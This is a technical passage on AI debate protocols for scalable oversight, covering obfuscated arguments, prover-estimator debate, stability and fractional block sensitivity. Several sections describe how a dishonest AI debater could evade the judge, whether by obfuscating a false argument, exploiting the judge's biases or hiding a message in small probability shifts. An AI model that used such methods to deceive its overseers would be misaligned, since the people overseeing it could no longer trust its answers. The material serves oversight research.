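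Alice can't obfuscate under these rules, because she must write down steps small enough for Bob to check individually. He carries out the computation himself and looks for the first step where hers differs. For *T* steps, his work is proportional to *T* log *T*, or about 20 million operations for a million steps, up to a constant factor. If people's answers don't vary, the judge asks a person at most one question. Lying is provably harder than refuting a lie in this setting, as the 2018 paper centrally claimed.

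In the factoring example, Bob could write out the primality test, which takes roughly 2,000 multiplications for a number the size of RSA-2048. Alice could not write out a check of every possible factor, which would take about 10³⁰⁸ lines, so she would lose even though Bob never finds a factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind documents such as laws and contracts, in which a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Paying lawyers to read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. Under this protocol, the lawyers would read only the disputed passage. The debaters would use what they had learned about human judgement to predict what people would say about the rest.

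### The price of a complete argument

The drawback is that somebody has to write the complete argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that writes software. It would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. With recursion, it would only have to explain the parts its opponent disputed.

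Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate asks the judge only one question, but that the debate still takes time proportional to *q*<sup>*d*</sup> for an argument with *q* parts per round and *d* rounds. Ten parts and twelve rounds produce a trillion final claims.

Breaking an AI system's computation into steps small enough for a person to follow can produce far too many steps, even if the number grows only polynomially, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out. A person could arguably follow any such computation in principle, because human judgement is a computation too. But if *n* steps become *n*³, a computation of 10,000 steps becomes one of a trillion. A model may also have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and justifying that rule to a person could take an argument as long as the data.

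When people's judgements vary, the judge has to ask many people about the disputed step. The theorem for this case in the doubly-efficient debate paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires that if errors shift every probability in the computation by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times δ. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*², but not with the length of the computation.

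A long conjunction has a very large *K*. If 10,000 independent judgements are each certain, their conjunction is certain too, but if each probability falls to 99.99%, the conjunction's probability falls to 37%. *K* is then about 10,000 and *K*² about 100 million, so the judge would do less work by asking about all 10,000 steps. The protocol saves the judge work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

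A constant number of questions can still be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million samples of human judgement on a single disputed step. The guarantee is modest: an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest one with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates would raise the honest side's chance to about 98%. The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

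Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful. In their alternative, the judge questions a single model and checks some of its claims. One version works for robust computations, whose answer stays the same if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. If errors in up to 1% of the judgements cannot change the answer, a false answer means that more than 1% are wrong. About 300 random checks would then find an error with 95% probability. The actual protocols are more complicated because the judge must also verify that the model asked the right questions.

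This approach fails when a computation's answer depends on every judgement being right. Chen and colleagues explain that the judge would then have to check them all, unless the judgements have some special mathematical structure. An opponent who can find the error is therefore most useful in a long conjunction, but that is also where an obfuscated argument makes the error hardest to find.

### What a correct argument can reveal

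A complete argument also gives Alice more opportunities to influence the judge. Doubly-efficient debate rewards her for winning, but there are usually many ways to win. Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026, with the example of the unsafe bridge, that she can choose among them to serve another aim.

They also give a search problem in which correct answers carry extra information. In terms of lodgings, suppose that 40 out of 1,000 have a free room, and Alice has to name one of those 40. Half the lodgings are in the north and half in the south. Either 30 of the free rooms are in the north and ten in the south, or the other way round. Alice tries lodgings at random until she finds a free room. Her answer is always correct, and the search takes equally long on average in both cases, but she is three times as likely to name a northern lodging in the first case as in the second. If the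 judge thought both cases equally likely beforehand, one northern answer would make the judge 75% sure that most of the free rooms are in the north.

Alice could also send a message deliberately by searching one half more often than the other. Bob would have no false claim to challenge, since every lodging she named would have a free room.

In the bridge debate, Alice sends her message through small shifts in her probabilities. Holland and colleagues prove that if the computation under debate gives "yes" two thirds of the time, she still wins between about 65% and 68% of debates against an honest Bob. Their lower limit on how much she reveals assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%. An argument made of nearly certain steps leaves her little room to shift her probabilities.

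These are mathematical results about the information in a transcript. A judge might not notice the message or believe it. Holland and colleagues suggested restricting access to transcripts, shortening debates or changing how precisely debaters report probabilities, but had not worked out how these measures would affect the verdicts' accuracy.

### Testing whether Alice knows the answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether an honest debater could win efficiently without anyone having to write out the whole argument. Recursion could save a lot of work. Suppose Alice answers a question in 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. The full argument has a million steps, but if Alice justifies only the step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But her first 1,000 steps may again include claims that neither debater can check.

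*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to expose this. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob can produce the factor. The method works only if Bob can create problems whose answers he knows and Alice cannot tell them from the problems in the real debate.

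Bob can't easily create a solved example for some kinds of problem. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, turns its input into an output that looks random. If the task is to find an input that gives one fixed output, Bob can't create a solved example without doing the same hard search. But if the required output can differ from one problem to the next, he can choose an input and compute its output.

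A reader raised the more basic objection that Alice's copy could answer "I don't know". Under the proposed rules, Bob would then have to pick one of her original claims. To use her answer against her, he would have to show that his problem was about as hard as the one in dispute, and the researchers had found no useful way to define equal difficulty. They were by then working on another protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob states how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one.

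## Putting probabilities on the parts

A debater who can't find the false part of an argument may still know roughly how likely each part is to be false. Prover-estimator debate is meant to let the debater win with that knowledge alone. It builds on two earlier rules, one that rewards honest probabilities and one for claims that depend on each other.

### Why an honest probability can lose

Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. Suppose Bob honestly says 98%, and Alice says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever came closer to the outcome, Alice wins every time the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. A model trained to win as often as possible will therefore learn to exaggerate.

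The remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the highest average score by stating the probabilities they really believe. Barnes and Christiano chose one based on KL distance, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In its simplest form, a debater who states probability *p* scores ln *p* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. The highest possible score is zero.

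| Stated probability | Score if true (98% of cases) | Score if false (2% of cases) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Alice: 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

Alice still scores higher 98% of the time, but only by 0.02 points. When the claim is false, Bob scores 5.3 points more than she does, which gives him the higher average. If the true probability is *t*, a debater who states probability *p* scores *t* ln *p* + (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest when *p* = *t*, so no other figure would give Bob a better average. The rule works only if debaters train to maximise their average score rather than their number of wins.

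In practice, a claim counts as true if the judge says it is. If the judge gets one verdict in a hundred wrong, in either direction, the judge will accept this claim 97.04% of the time, so that is the best figure to state. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater who says 100% gets a score of minus infinity if the judge wrongly rejects the claim, so even an honest debater has to allow for the judge's errors.

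### Claims that depend on each other

Suppose Alice argues that claims A and B are both true and together prove her answer. Bob is confident for other reasons that her answer is wrong, so he believes A and B can't both be true, but he has no idea which is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true.

Barnes and Christiano therefore made each answer conditional on the author's previous answers. Bob says that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has a 0% chance if A is true. The chance that both are true is then 0.5 × 0 = 0, which is what he believes.

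The same method works for longer arguments. If exactly one of ten claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, Bob gives the first claim a 9/10 chance of being true. If the first is true, the second has an 8/9 chance, and so on. The ninth has a 1/2 chance if the first eight are true, and the tenth has no chance if the first nine are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all ten claims are true, which is zero.

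The 2020 rules already included both ideas, yet Barnes and Christiano still had no answer to obfuscated arguments. A debate about a hundred claims ends at one of them. Suppose one of the hundred is false, and Bob gives whichever claim the debate ends at a 99% chance of being true, while Alice gives it 99.99%. Bob's average score is higher by 0.036 points, but all of that comes from the one debate in a hundred that ends at the false claim. With a million claims, debates in training would almost never end at the false one. Bob's best evidence is his confidence that the whole argument fails, but the score at the end of the debate doesn't use it.

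### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in which Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only estimates probabilities. The protocol scores Bob's confidence in the whole argument against his confidence in its parts. Unlike in earlier protocols, Alice chooses which part to pursue.

The debate begins with Alice's answer to a yes-or-no question and Bob's probability that the correct answer is "yes". A program draws "yes" or "no" at random with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

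1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false. He can build it from conditional probabilities, as in the example with ten claims.
4. A program draws one combination from this distribution, and the aggregator computes whether the current claim would be true.
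5. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, and Bob's probability for it carries over to the next round.

In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw. The judge's opinion of the claims is not used before then.

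Suppose Bob gives "You can go to Alaska in June" a 40% chance. Alice says this is too low and offers her three reasons: the budget, the room and the leave. Bob then gives a distribution with a 70% chance that all three are true. Alice has a 70% chance of gaining 0.6 and a 30% chance of losing 0.4, so she gains 0.3 on average, which equals the gap between Bob's two figures.

The reward works like a bet in which Bob sets the price and Alice chooses to buy or sell. Bob can avoid losing only if his probabilities are consistent from one round to the next and match the judge's verdicts at the end. If he says 99.99% when the true probability is 98%, Alice can gain about 0.02 on average by saying "too high".

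In the revised protocol, each round's reward is larger than the previous round's by a factor of ρ, and the final round counts in full. As in cross-examination, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the facts for the judge to check in the final round, so the facts must all come from one consistent argument.

### One false part that nobody can locate

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick the false one. Under this protocol, he gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 90% chance, since each is equally likely to be the false one.

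His figures are consistent because, in his distribution, the ten subclaims are never all true at once. If he had treated them as independent, the probability that all ten were true would have been 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Alice could then have said that his probability of zero for the main claim was too low and gained 0.35 on average.

Alice now has to pick a subclaim. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. Saying "too high" does no better.

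She can split the subclaim into ten more parts and obfuscate again. Bob then says there is a 90% chance that all ten are true and a 10% chance that exactly one is false, so each has a 99% chance of being true. After six rounds, he gives any single claim only a one-in-a-million chance of being false. He would have had only that chance of winning if he had picked claims at random, but here he never has to find the mistake.

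Alice also misses the small reward at the start, because Bob's probability for her false answer is zero. The correct answer would have earned her that reward.

### The same doubts against a true argument

Bob can give the same probabilities when all of Alice's subclaims are true. If he gives her true claim a probability of zero and says that one of its ten parts must be false, his probabilities are again consistent. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 10 percentage points on each part. After three rounds, he is off by 0.1 percentage points on each of the thousand final claims, so Alice can win only 0.001 from the judge's verdict.

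Whether lying benefits Bob depends on how fast the rewards grow. If they double each round (ρ = 2), the reward at the start is 1/2⁴, or 0.0625. By lying, Bob deprives Alice of that amount and loses only 0.001. If they grow tenfold each round (ρ = 10), he deprives her of only 0.0001 and still loses 0.001, so he does better by being honest. But Alice's reward for a correct answer is then tiny, and each extra round divides it by another ten.

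A different kind of argument would protect Alice. Suppose she supports her claim with nine pieces of evidence, and the claim is true if most of them are true. To say that the claim has no chance of being true, Bob must say that at least five of the nine are false, so he is off by at least 56 percentage points on one of them. If each piece of evidence rests on nine others in the same way, he is still off by at least 17 percentage points after three rounds. If rewards double each round, Bob loses 0.17 by lying and deprives Alice of 0.0625.

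### The definition of stability and its correction

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term stability for the property that separates these two arguments. In their original definition from 2025, *p*ᵢ is the correct probability for subclaim *i*, and *p*ᵢ′ is a slightly different one, both conditional on the truth values of the previous subclaims. *F* is the aggregator. A decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if, whenever every *p*ᵢ′ is within ε of *p*ᵢ,

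|P[*F* = 1 under *p*] − P[*F* = 1 under *p*′]| < ρε,

with ρ less than 1. Errors therefore have to shrink on the way from the parts to the whole. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain this with an argument where Bob should be 95% sure of the main claim if he is 90% sure of each part. Three independent pieces of evidence decided by majority vote meet this standard. If each has a 90% chance of being true, at least two are true with a probability of 97.2%.

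The problem is that Bob doesn't have to treat the pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose he says there is a 15% chance that exactly two of the three pieces are false, and that each pair is equally likely. Each piece still has a 90% chance of being true, but the main claim now has only an 85% chance. His conditional probabilities are very wrong. If the first piece is false, he gives the second a 50% chance of being false too. But he gives the first piece only a 10% chance of being false, so Alice can't make much money from this error. On average, she can exploit only the errors in his marginal probabilities, meaning his overall probability for each part.

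A revision of July 2026 therefore defines stability with marginal probabilities. Let *t*ᵢ be the true value of subclaim *i*, and let *z*ᵢ be its value in a draw from Bob's distribution. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every distribution Bob could give,

P[*z*ᵢ ≠ *t*ᵢ] ≤ ε for every *i* implies P[*F*(*z*) ≠ *F*(*t*)] ≤ ρε.

Under this definition, ρ is at least 1, because Bob can always say that all the errors needed to overturn the conclusion occur together. It is 1.5 for three pieces of evidence that are all true, 1.8 for nine, and 10 for a conjunction of ten true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of computation of how easily a few wrong subclaims can overturn a larger claim.

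The correction affects the paper's main suggestion for making arguments stable. In the 2025 version, Alice supports every basic step of a long argument with several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote on each step. John von Neumann used the same method to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Majority voting works under the original definition, where Bob can only make small errors that mostly cancel out.

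Under the revised definition, extra evidence for each step doesn't stabilise a long conjunction. Suppose ten steps each have nine pieces of evidence. Bob can claim that one step is false, along with five of its nine pieces of evidence, without knowing which step or which pieces. He then gives each piece only a 5.6% chance of being false, but gives the conclusion no chance of being true. The extra evidence would help only if something prevented him from claiming that the errors occur together.

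### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem, completeness, guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> over *d* rounds, however powerful Bob is, if she can correctly answer every question in her decomposition and each split is ρ-stable. The proof works by adding up what Bob can gain by lying. His error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ from one round to the next, while the rewards grow by the same factor, so he always loses more when his lie is exposed than he gained at the start.

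An argument with six rounds and nine pieces of evidence in each split has 531,441 final claims. But ρ can be as low as 1.8, in which case Alice's reward is about 1/61. This is a much stronger training signal than Bob would get by picking claims at random in the hope of finding a single mistake.

Soundness is the corresponding theorem about a dishonest Alice, and it doesn't require stability. For any strategy that Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who limits her average reward to

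(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can reduce with more computation. If ρ is 2 and there are three rounds, an honest Alice gets 0.0625, and one who answers 80% of questions correctly gets at most 0.05 plus η.

To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues build probabilities for Bob that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. They start with equal probabilities for all combinations. As long as Alice has a way to exploit Bob's errors, they adjust the probabilities to remove it, and they prove that a limited number of adjustments is enough. Each adjustment uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so this procedure can't be run. The proof shows that a good, fairly small Bob exists, but finding him is left to training.

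Bob needs a probability for each of the 2<sup>*q*</sup> combinations of *q* subclaims, so his work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. In the revised proof, the size of his strategy is proportional to *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup>. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims, about 11 billion for ten and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for twenty. Each split therefore has to produce only a few subclaims. A vote among 99 published papers, for example, would be infeasible in a single round.

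The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Alice can be wrong about some of them, and the rewards in a single debate depend partly on chance, so they are only loosely related to whether her answer was right. Developers can tell from her average reward whether training has worked, but they can't tell from individual rewards which answers to distrust.

The theorems describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response. Alice has to go first because the proof constructs Bob by repeatedly playing against her fixed strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend imitating this in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues have since designed a protocol for the same class of problems that works for each question individually and makes honesty each side's best strategy whatever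 the other does. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that agents they trained on prover-estimator games learned degenerate strategies instead of reaching the honest equilibrium.

Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's essay asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with ten parts, she could plant a false one, let Bob give it a 90% chance, then pick it and say "too high". She would gain 0.9 by exposing the flaw she planted. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that letting Bob see Alice's reasoning should help. He accepted that the results would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

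Another reader raised the case of a judge with a consistent bias, such as one who always finds gloomy claims improbable. Alice could word her subclaims to exploit this. Bob would then have to disagree with the judge or contradict his own earlier figures, and he would lose money either way. Irving agreed that systematic biases could undermine the method, but thought it might be possible to find protocols robust to some kinds of systematic error.

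### True arguments that lose

A true answer can fail under this protocol if the only available argument for it is a long conjunction. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's essay, Barnes pointed out that the original definition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

The revised definition is less absolute. A conjunction of two parts has a ρ of 2, so Alice can defend a conjunction of 64 claims by splitting it in half six times. But her reward is 1/2⁷, or 1/128, and it halves each time the number of claims doubles. Splitting the conjunction into more parts at each step doesn't help, because ρ rises in proportion to the number of parts. For a proof with a million steps, the reward would be about 1/2,000,000.

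This excludes many arguments that experts rely on. Showing that RSA-2048 is composite requires a correct primality test and about 2,000 correct multiplications. Bob can cast a little doubt on each step, just as he can when Alice claims that the number has no factors. Barnes commented that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 update. The question there was how to distinguish an honest argument from an obfuscated one, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't resolve it. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

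Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for questions of judgement. Researchers who combine the results of many studies often check whether their conclusion still holds when they leave out any one study. In the paper's programming example, Alice submits a large code change, and Bob suspects a bug but can't find it. Alice responds with enough tests that the code probably works even if some of the tests prove little. If her code is so tangled that neither of them can find its bugs, Bob gives her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of these are unreasonable.

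It is unclear how often such evidence exists. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Extra evidence makes an argument more stable but also longer. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from their sense of which proof is natural or clear, and Pfau found it hard to say what independent evidence for that would look like.

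Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is independent, because the protocol doesn't check this. Three newspaper reports that repeat one press release are in effect a single piece of evidence. If developers rely on majority votes to make arguments stable, a mistake about independence can affect safety as well as usefulness by producing a wrong answer.

### Stability in the safety case sketch

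Buhl's safety case sketch, which appeared shortly before the protocol, shows why a developer would need stability. The sketch describes a hypothetical computation, *M*, that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every path. *M* would take far too much compute to run, but the sketch assumes that it would give correct answers. Debate is meant to produce the same answers with much less compute.

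Training never reaches a perfect equilibrium, so the debaters would reproduce *M* only approximately. The developer therefore has to show that small changes in the probabilities inside *M* don't change its answers. The sketch leaves a blank space for the evidence supporting this claim. The 2026 correction makes the claim harder to support, because the developer must now consider small errors that all occur together.

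Buhl argues that instability would make the system less useful but not unsafe, because the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. The published theorems give a weaker guarantee. They limit Alice's average reward but include no step that detects an unstable question and withholds her answer. If most questions about AI research were unstable, debate training would also give the agent little reason to answer them correctly, because it would receive almost no reward for a true answer it couldn't defend.

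The sketch suggests avoiding the problem either by rewarding honesty instead of correctness or by replacing *M* with a stable computation, which the developer would have to show gives the same answers as *M*. The sketch also points out that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't punish Alice for changing the meaning of a word between subclaims, as with "displacement" in the iceberg debate. Buhl hopes that a later protocol will combine the two rules.

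## Limiting how much may depend on one part

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate. The protocol limits how easily a few wrong parts could overturn Alice's conclusion. Bob then picks a part at random instead of estimating how likely each part is to be true.

In the earlier example, Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption. If she counts 66 papers in favour and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the assumption. Bob doesn't know which ones, but if he picks a paper from her count at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding one of them. If she had counted only 50, his chance could be as low as 2%. Under the new protocol, Bob can object that the argument from 50 papers is too sensitive to errors, and Alice loses.

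### How the protocol works

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, a number of rounds *d* and a limit ρ on sensitivity. Alice then answers the question. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each is true or false. The aggregator must turn these answers into the answer she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob computes how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
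3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using weights from the same computation. In the next round, Alice has to defend her answer to that subclaim.

After the last round, the judge decides the one claim that remains. Alice wins if she gave the same answer as the judge.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in that set changes her conclusion. When she counts 66 papers out of 99, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

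Ordinary block sensitivity is the number of sensitive blocks that fit side by side without overlapping. Here it is three, because three blocks of 17 use up 51 of the 66 papers and the other 15 are too few for a fourth. The fractional version lets blocks overlap. Each sensitive block *B* gets a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, and the blocks that contain any one subclaim may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under these rules:

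maximise Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, where *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

In the example, the best solution gives every block of 17 the same weight, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

This is a linear program, meaning that both the total and the limits are simple weighted sums. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and the two have the same solution value. The dual here puts a weight *t*ᵢ on each subclaim instead of each block:

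minimise Σᵢ *t*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get nothing. The total is again 66/17.

Bob can use both programs. To prove that an argument is too sensitive, he shows a set of block weights that add up to more than ρ. If the argument passes, he picks subclaim *i* with probability equal to its dual weight *t*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the dual weights. For the 66 papers, this means picking each with equal probability.

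The measure is older than AI debate. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits it to Avishay Tal in 2013 and to Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan in 2016. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. Up to a constant factor, the measure equals the number of entries a verifier must look up on average to check an untrusted proof, which Scott Aaronson defined in 2008.

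The programs are hard to solve in general because an argument can have exponentially many sensitive blocks. In a majority vote, however, all the papers that Alice counts play the same role, so the solution is simple even for 99 papers, which is too many for a single round of prover-estimator debate.

### "And", "or" and majority votes

The table gives the fractional block sensitivity, or score, of some typical statements. For the second and fourth statements, Alice gives answers that make her conclusion depend on a single lodging.

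| Alice's statement | Errors that would overturn it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "All ten lodgings have space" | Any one of the ten | 10 |
| "At least one of the ten has space, namely the campsite" | The campsite | 1 |
| "None of the ten has space" | Any one of the ten | 10 |
| "Not all of the ten have space, because the lodge is full" | The lodge | 1 |
| "66 of the 99 papers support it, so most do" | Any 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
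| "50 of the 99 papers support it, so most do" | Any one of the 50 | 50 |

The first four scores follow from the everyday meanings of "and" and "or". Asserting a conjunction of *q* parts scores *q* because all of them must be true. Asserting a disjunction scores 1 because only one part must be true. Denial swaps the two scores, by De Morgan's laws.

In Hintikka-style games, Alice picks the part to test in exactly the cases that score 1 here. If she names the campsite, Bob's weights make him pick it every time. He never asks about the other nine lodgings, so she doesn't need to know anything about them. In the cases that score *q*, Bob picks the part in both systems, but here he draws it at random and doesn't have to know which part is false.

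The statement "If A then B" works like an "or", so asserting it scores 1. Denying it means asserting both A and not B, which scores 2.

A majority vote scores between "and" and "or", depending on the margin. If all 99 of 99 papers agree, the score is just under 2. If two thirds agree, it is close to 4, however many papers there are.

Alice can't escape the limit by exaggerating her margin. If exactly 50 papers support the assumption, her conclusion is true, but an honest count scores 50, and with a limit of 4 she loses. If she claims 66 instead, 16 of those answers are false, and Bob has a 24% chance of drawing one. If only 49 papers supported the assumption, her conclusion would be false, and the same claim would contain 17 false answers, giving Bob a 26% chance. A few random checks can't distinguish these two situations, so the protocol isn't designed to settle votes this close.

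### Catching a false answer

If Alice's answer is false and every split of her argument passes the test, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. The proof follows a false answer down through the rounds:

1. Alice is defending a false answer. If all her answers to the subclaims were correct, the aggregator would give the correct answer to the larger claim. So at least one of them is wrong.
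2. Correcting all her wrong answers would change the conclusion, so the subclaims she got wrong form a sensitive block.
3. In the dual program, every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a subclaim from this block with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice starts the next round defending another false answer. The chance that this happens in all *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and the judge then finds her last answer false.

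Bob never needs to know which answers are wrong, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage beyond what the limit already allows.

The difference between a conjunction and a majority vote grows quickly with the number of rounds. The table compares three rounds of ten-part conjunctions with three rounds of votes among 99 subclaims in which Alice claims a two-thirds majority each time.

| | Ten-part conjunctions | Two-thirds majorities |
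|---|---|---|
| Limit needed in each round | 10 | 4 |
| Final claims in the whole argument | 1,000 | 970,299 |
| Guaranteed chance of catching a false answer | 1/1,000 | 1/64 |
| Debates needed for a 95% chance | 2,995 | 191 |

For the conjunctions, reading all the final claims is again less work than repeating the debate. For the majorities, the judge decides 191 claims instead of almost a million.

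As in prover-estimator debate, Alice can still present a long conjunction by repeatedly splitting it in half, because each split scores only 2. For 1,024 claims, the guarantee then falls to 1/1,024, the same as for picking one claim at random. To keep the guarantee useful, the protocol must limit the number of rounds as well as ρ. Li and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and needing more debates to check them.

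The guarantee is a minimum, and Bob can do better if he has a good idea of where the error is. He could follow his suspicions in half of the debates and use the computed weights in the rest. If his suspicions were worthless, the guarantee would only be halved.

### Honest mistakes

An honest Alice wins every debate if she has an argument within the limit and can answer all its subclaims correctly. In a vote among 99 papers, she is unlikely to get every one right. If three of the 66 papers she counts are flawed, her conclusion still holds, but she loses whenever Bob draws one of those three. Over ten one-round debates, he has a 37% chance of drawing at least one. For a false conclusion with 17 flawed papers, the chance is 95%. A developer who rejected her answer after a single loss would reject many true answers.

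The judge's mistakes have the same effect. If the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates. In the three-round majority argument, an Alice with a false answer might lose only about 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 95% reliability takes several hundred debates. In the three-round conjunction, the rates could be 1% and 1.1%, and telling them apart would take more than 100,000 debates.

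### Honesty as a dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other side does. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob plays the same way against every Alice, by computing the weights and drawing.

If Alice's answer is true and she has an argument within the limit, she wins every debate by answering honestly, whichever subclaims Bob draws. If her answer is false, no choice of subclaims can reduce her chance of losing below 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. If the debate is repeated enough times, Bob's method almost always exposes the false answer. This holds for each question separately.

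Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is dominant, but their paper is theoretical. The training signal could still be weak, because in the three-round majority argument a lying Alice might win 63 of 64 debates, while an honest one wins all 64.

Bob needs no knowledge of the subject, because he has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion but not know whether they are true. Once the aggregator is machine-readable, an ordinary program could play his part. This makes him a reliable opponent against obfuscated arguments, but the guarantee does not benefit from anything an expert opponent might know.

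### Why more efficient checking is impossible without further assumptions

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the work of checking. They assume that Bob is honest, that he and the judge share everything they know, and that both can see the whole argument. If every split has a score of at least ρ, Bob and the judge must together look up at least 0.8 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> final claims to be right 90% of the time. This is 800 claims for the three rounds of conjunctions and 47 for the three rounds of 66-to-33 votes.

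This is because Bob and the judge have to spread a limited number of checks over all the parts. In a conjunction of ten, at least one part gets at most a tenth of the checks. In the vote among 99 papers, some set of 17 papers that Alice counts gets at most 17/66 of them. If all her errors are in that set, the argument looks exactly like an honest one to Bob and the judge until they check one of those papers. With further rounds, these fractions multiply together.

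Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this result, even though its judge asks only one question, because the bound also counts Bob's look-ups. In that protocol, Bob works through every final claim himself.

The proof assumes that the final claims are all different questions. If the ten parts of a conjunction all came down to the same question, one answer would settle them. More importantly, the proof assumes that human judgement is a black box, so Bob and the judge can find out what a person would say about a claim only by asking.

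Real debaters often have other ways to find a flaw. A physicist, for example, may suspect one step of an argument before looking anything up. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could benefit from Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's essay, Barnes hoped for a protocol that would accept long, delicate arguments if the debaters could easily tell which branch contained a flaw. Her example was a primality test, where mathematical concepts let the debaters quickly see whether a proposed lemma is correct. They have no comparable help with the argument that divides possible factors into ranges.

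Another way to avoid the bound is to assume that the answers follow a mathematical pattern. Chen and colleagues assume that they behave like a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at relatively few points, so a lie about one would be detectable at almost every point. In their protocol, the judge has to look up only one answer, even if the conclusion depends on all of them. They show how to put a database into this form, but doing the same for human judgement would be harder. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgement.

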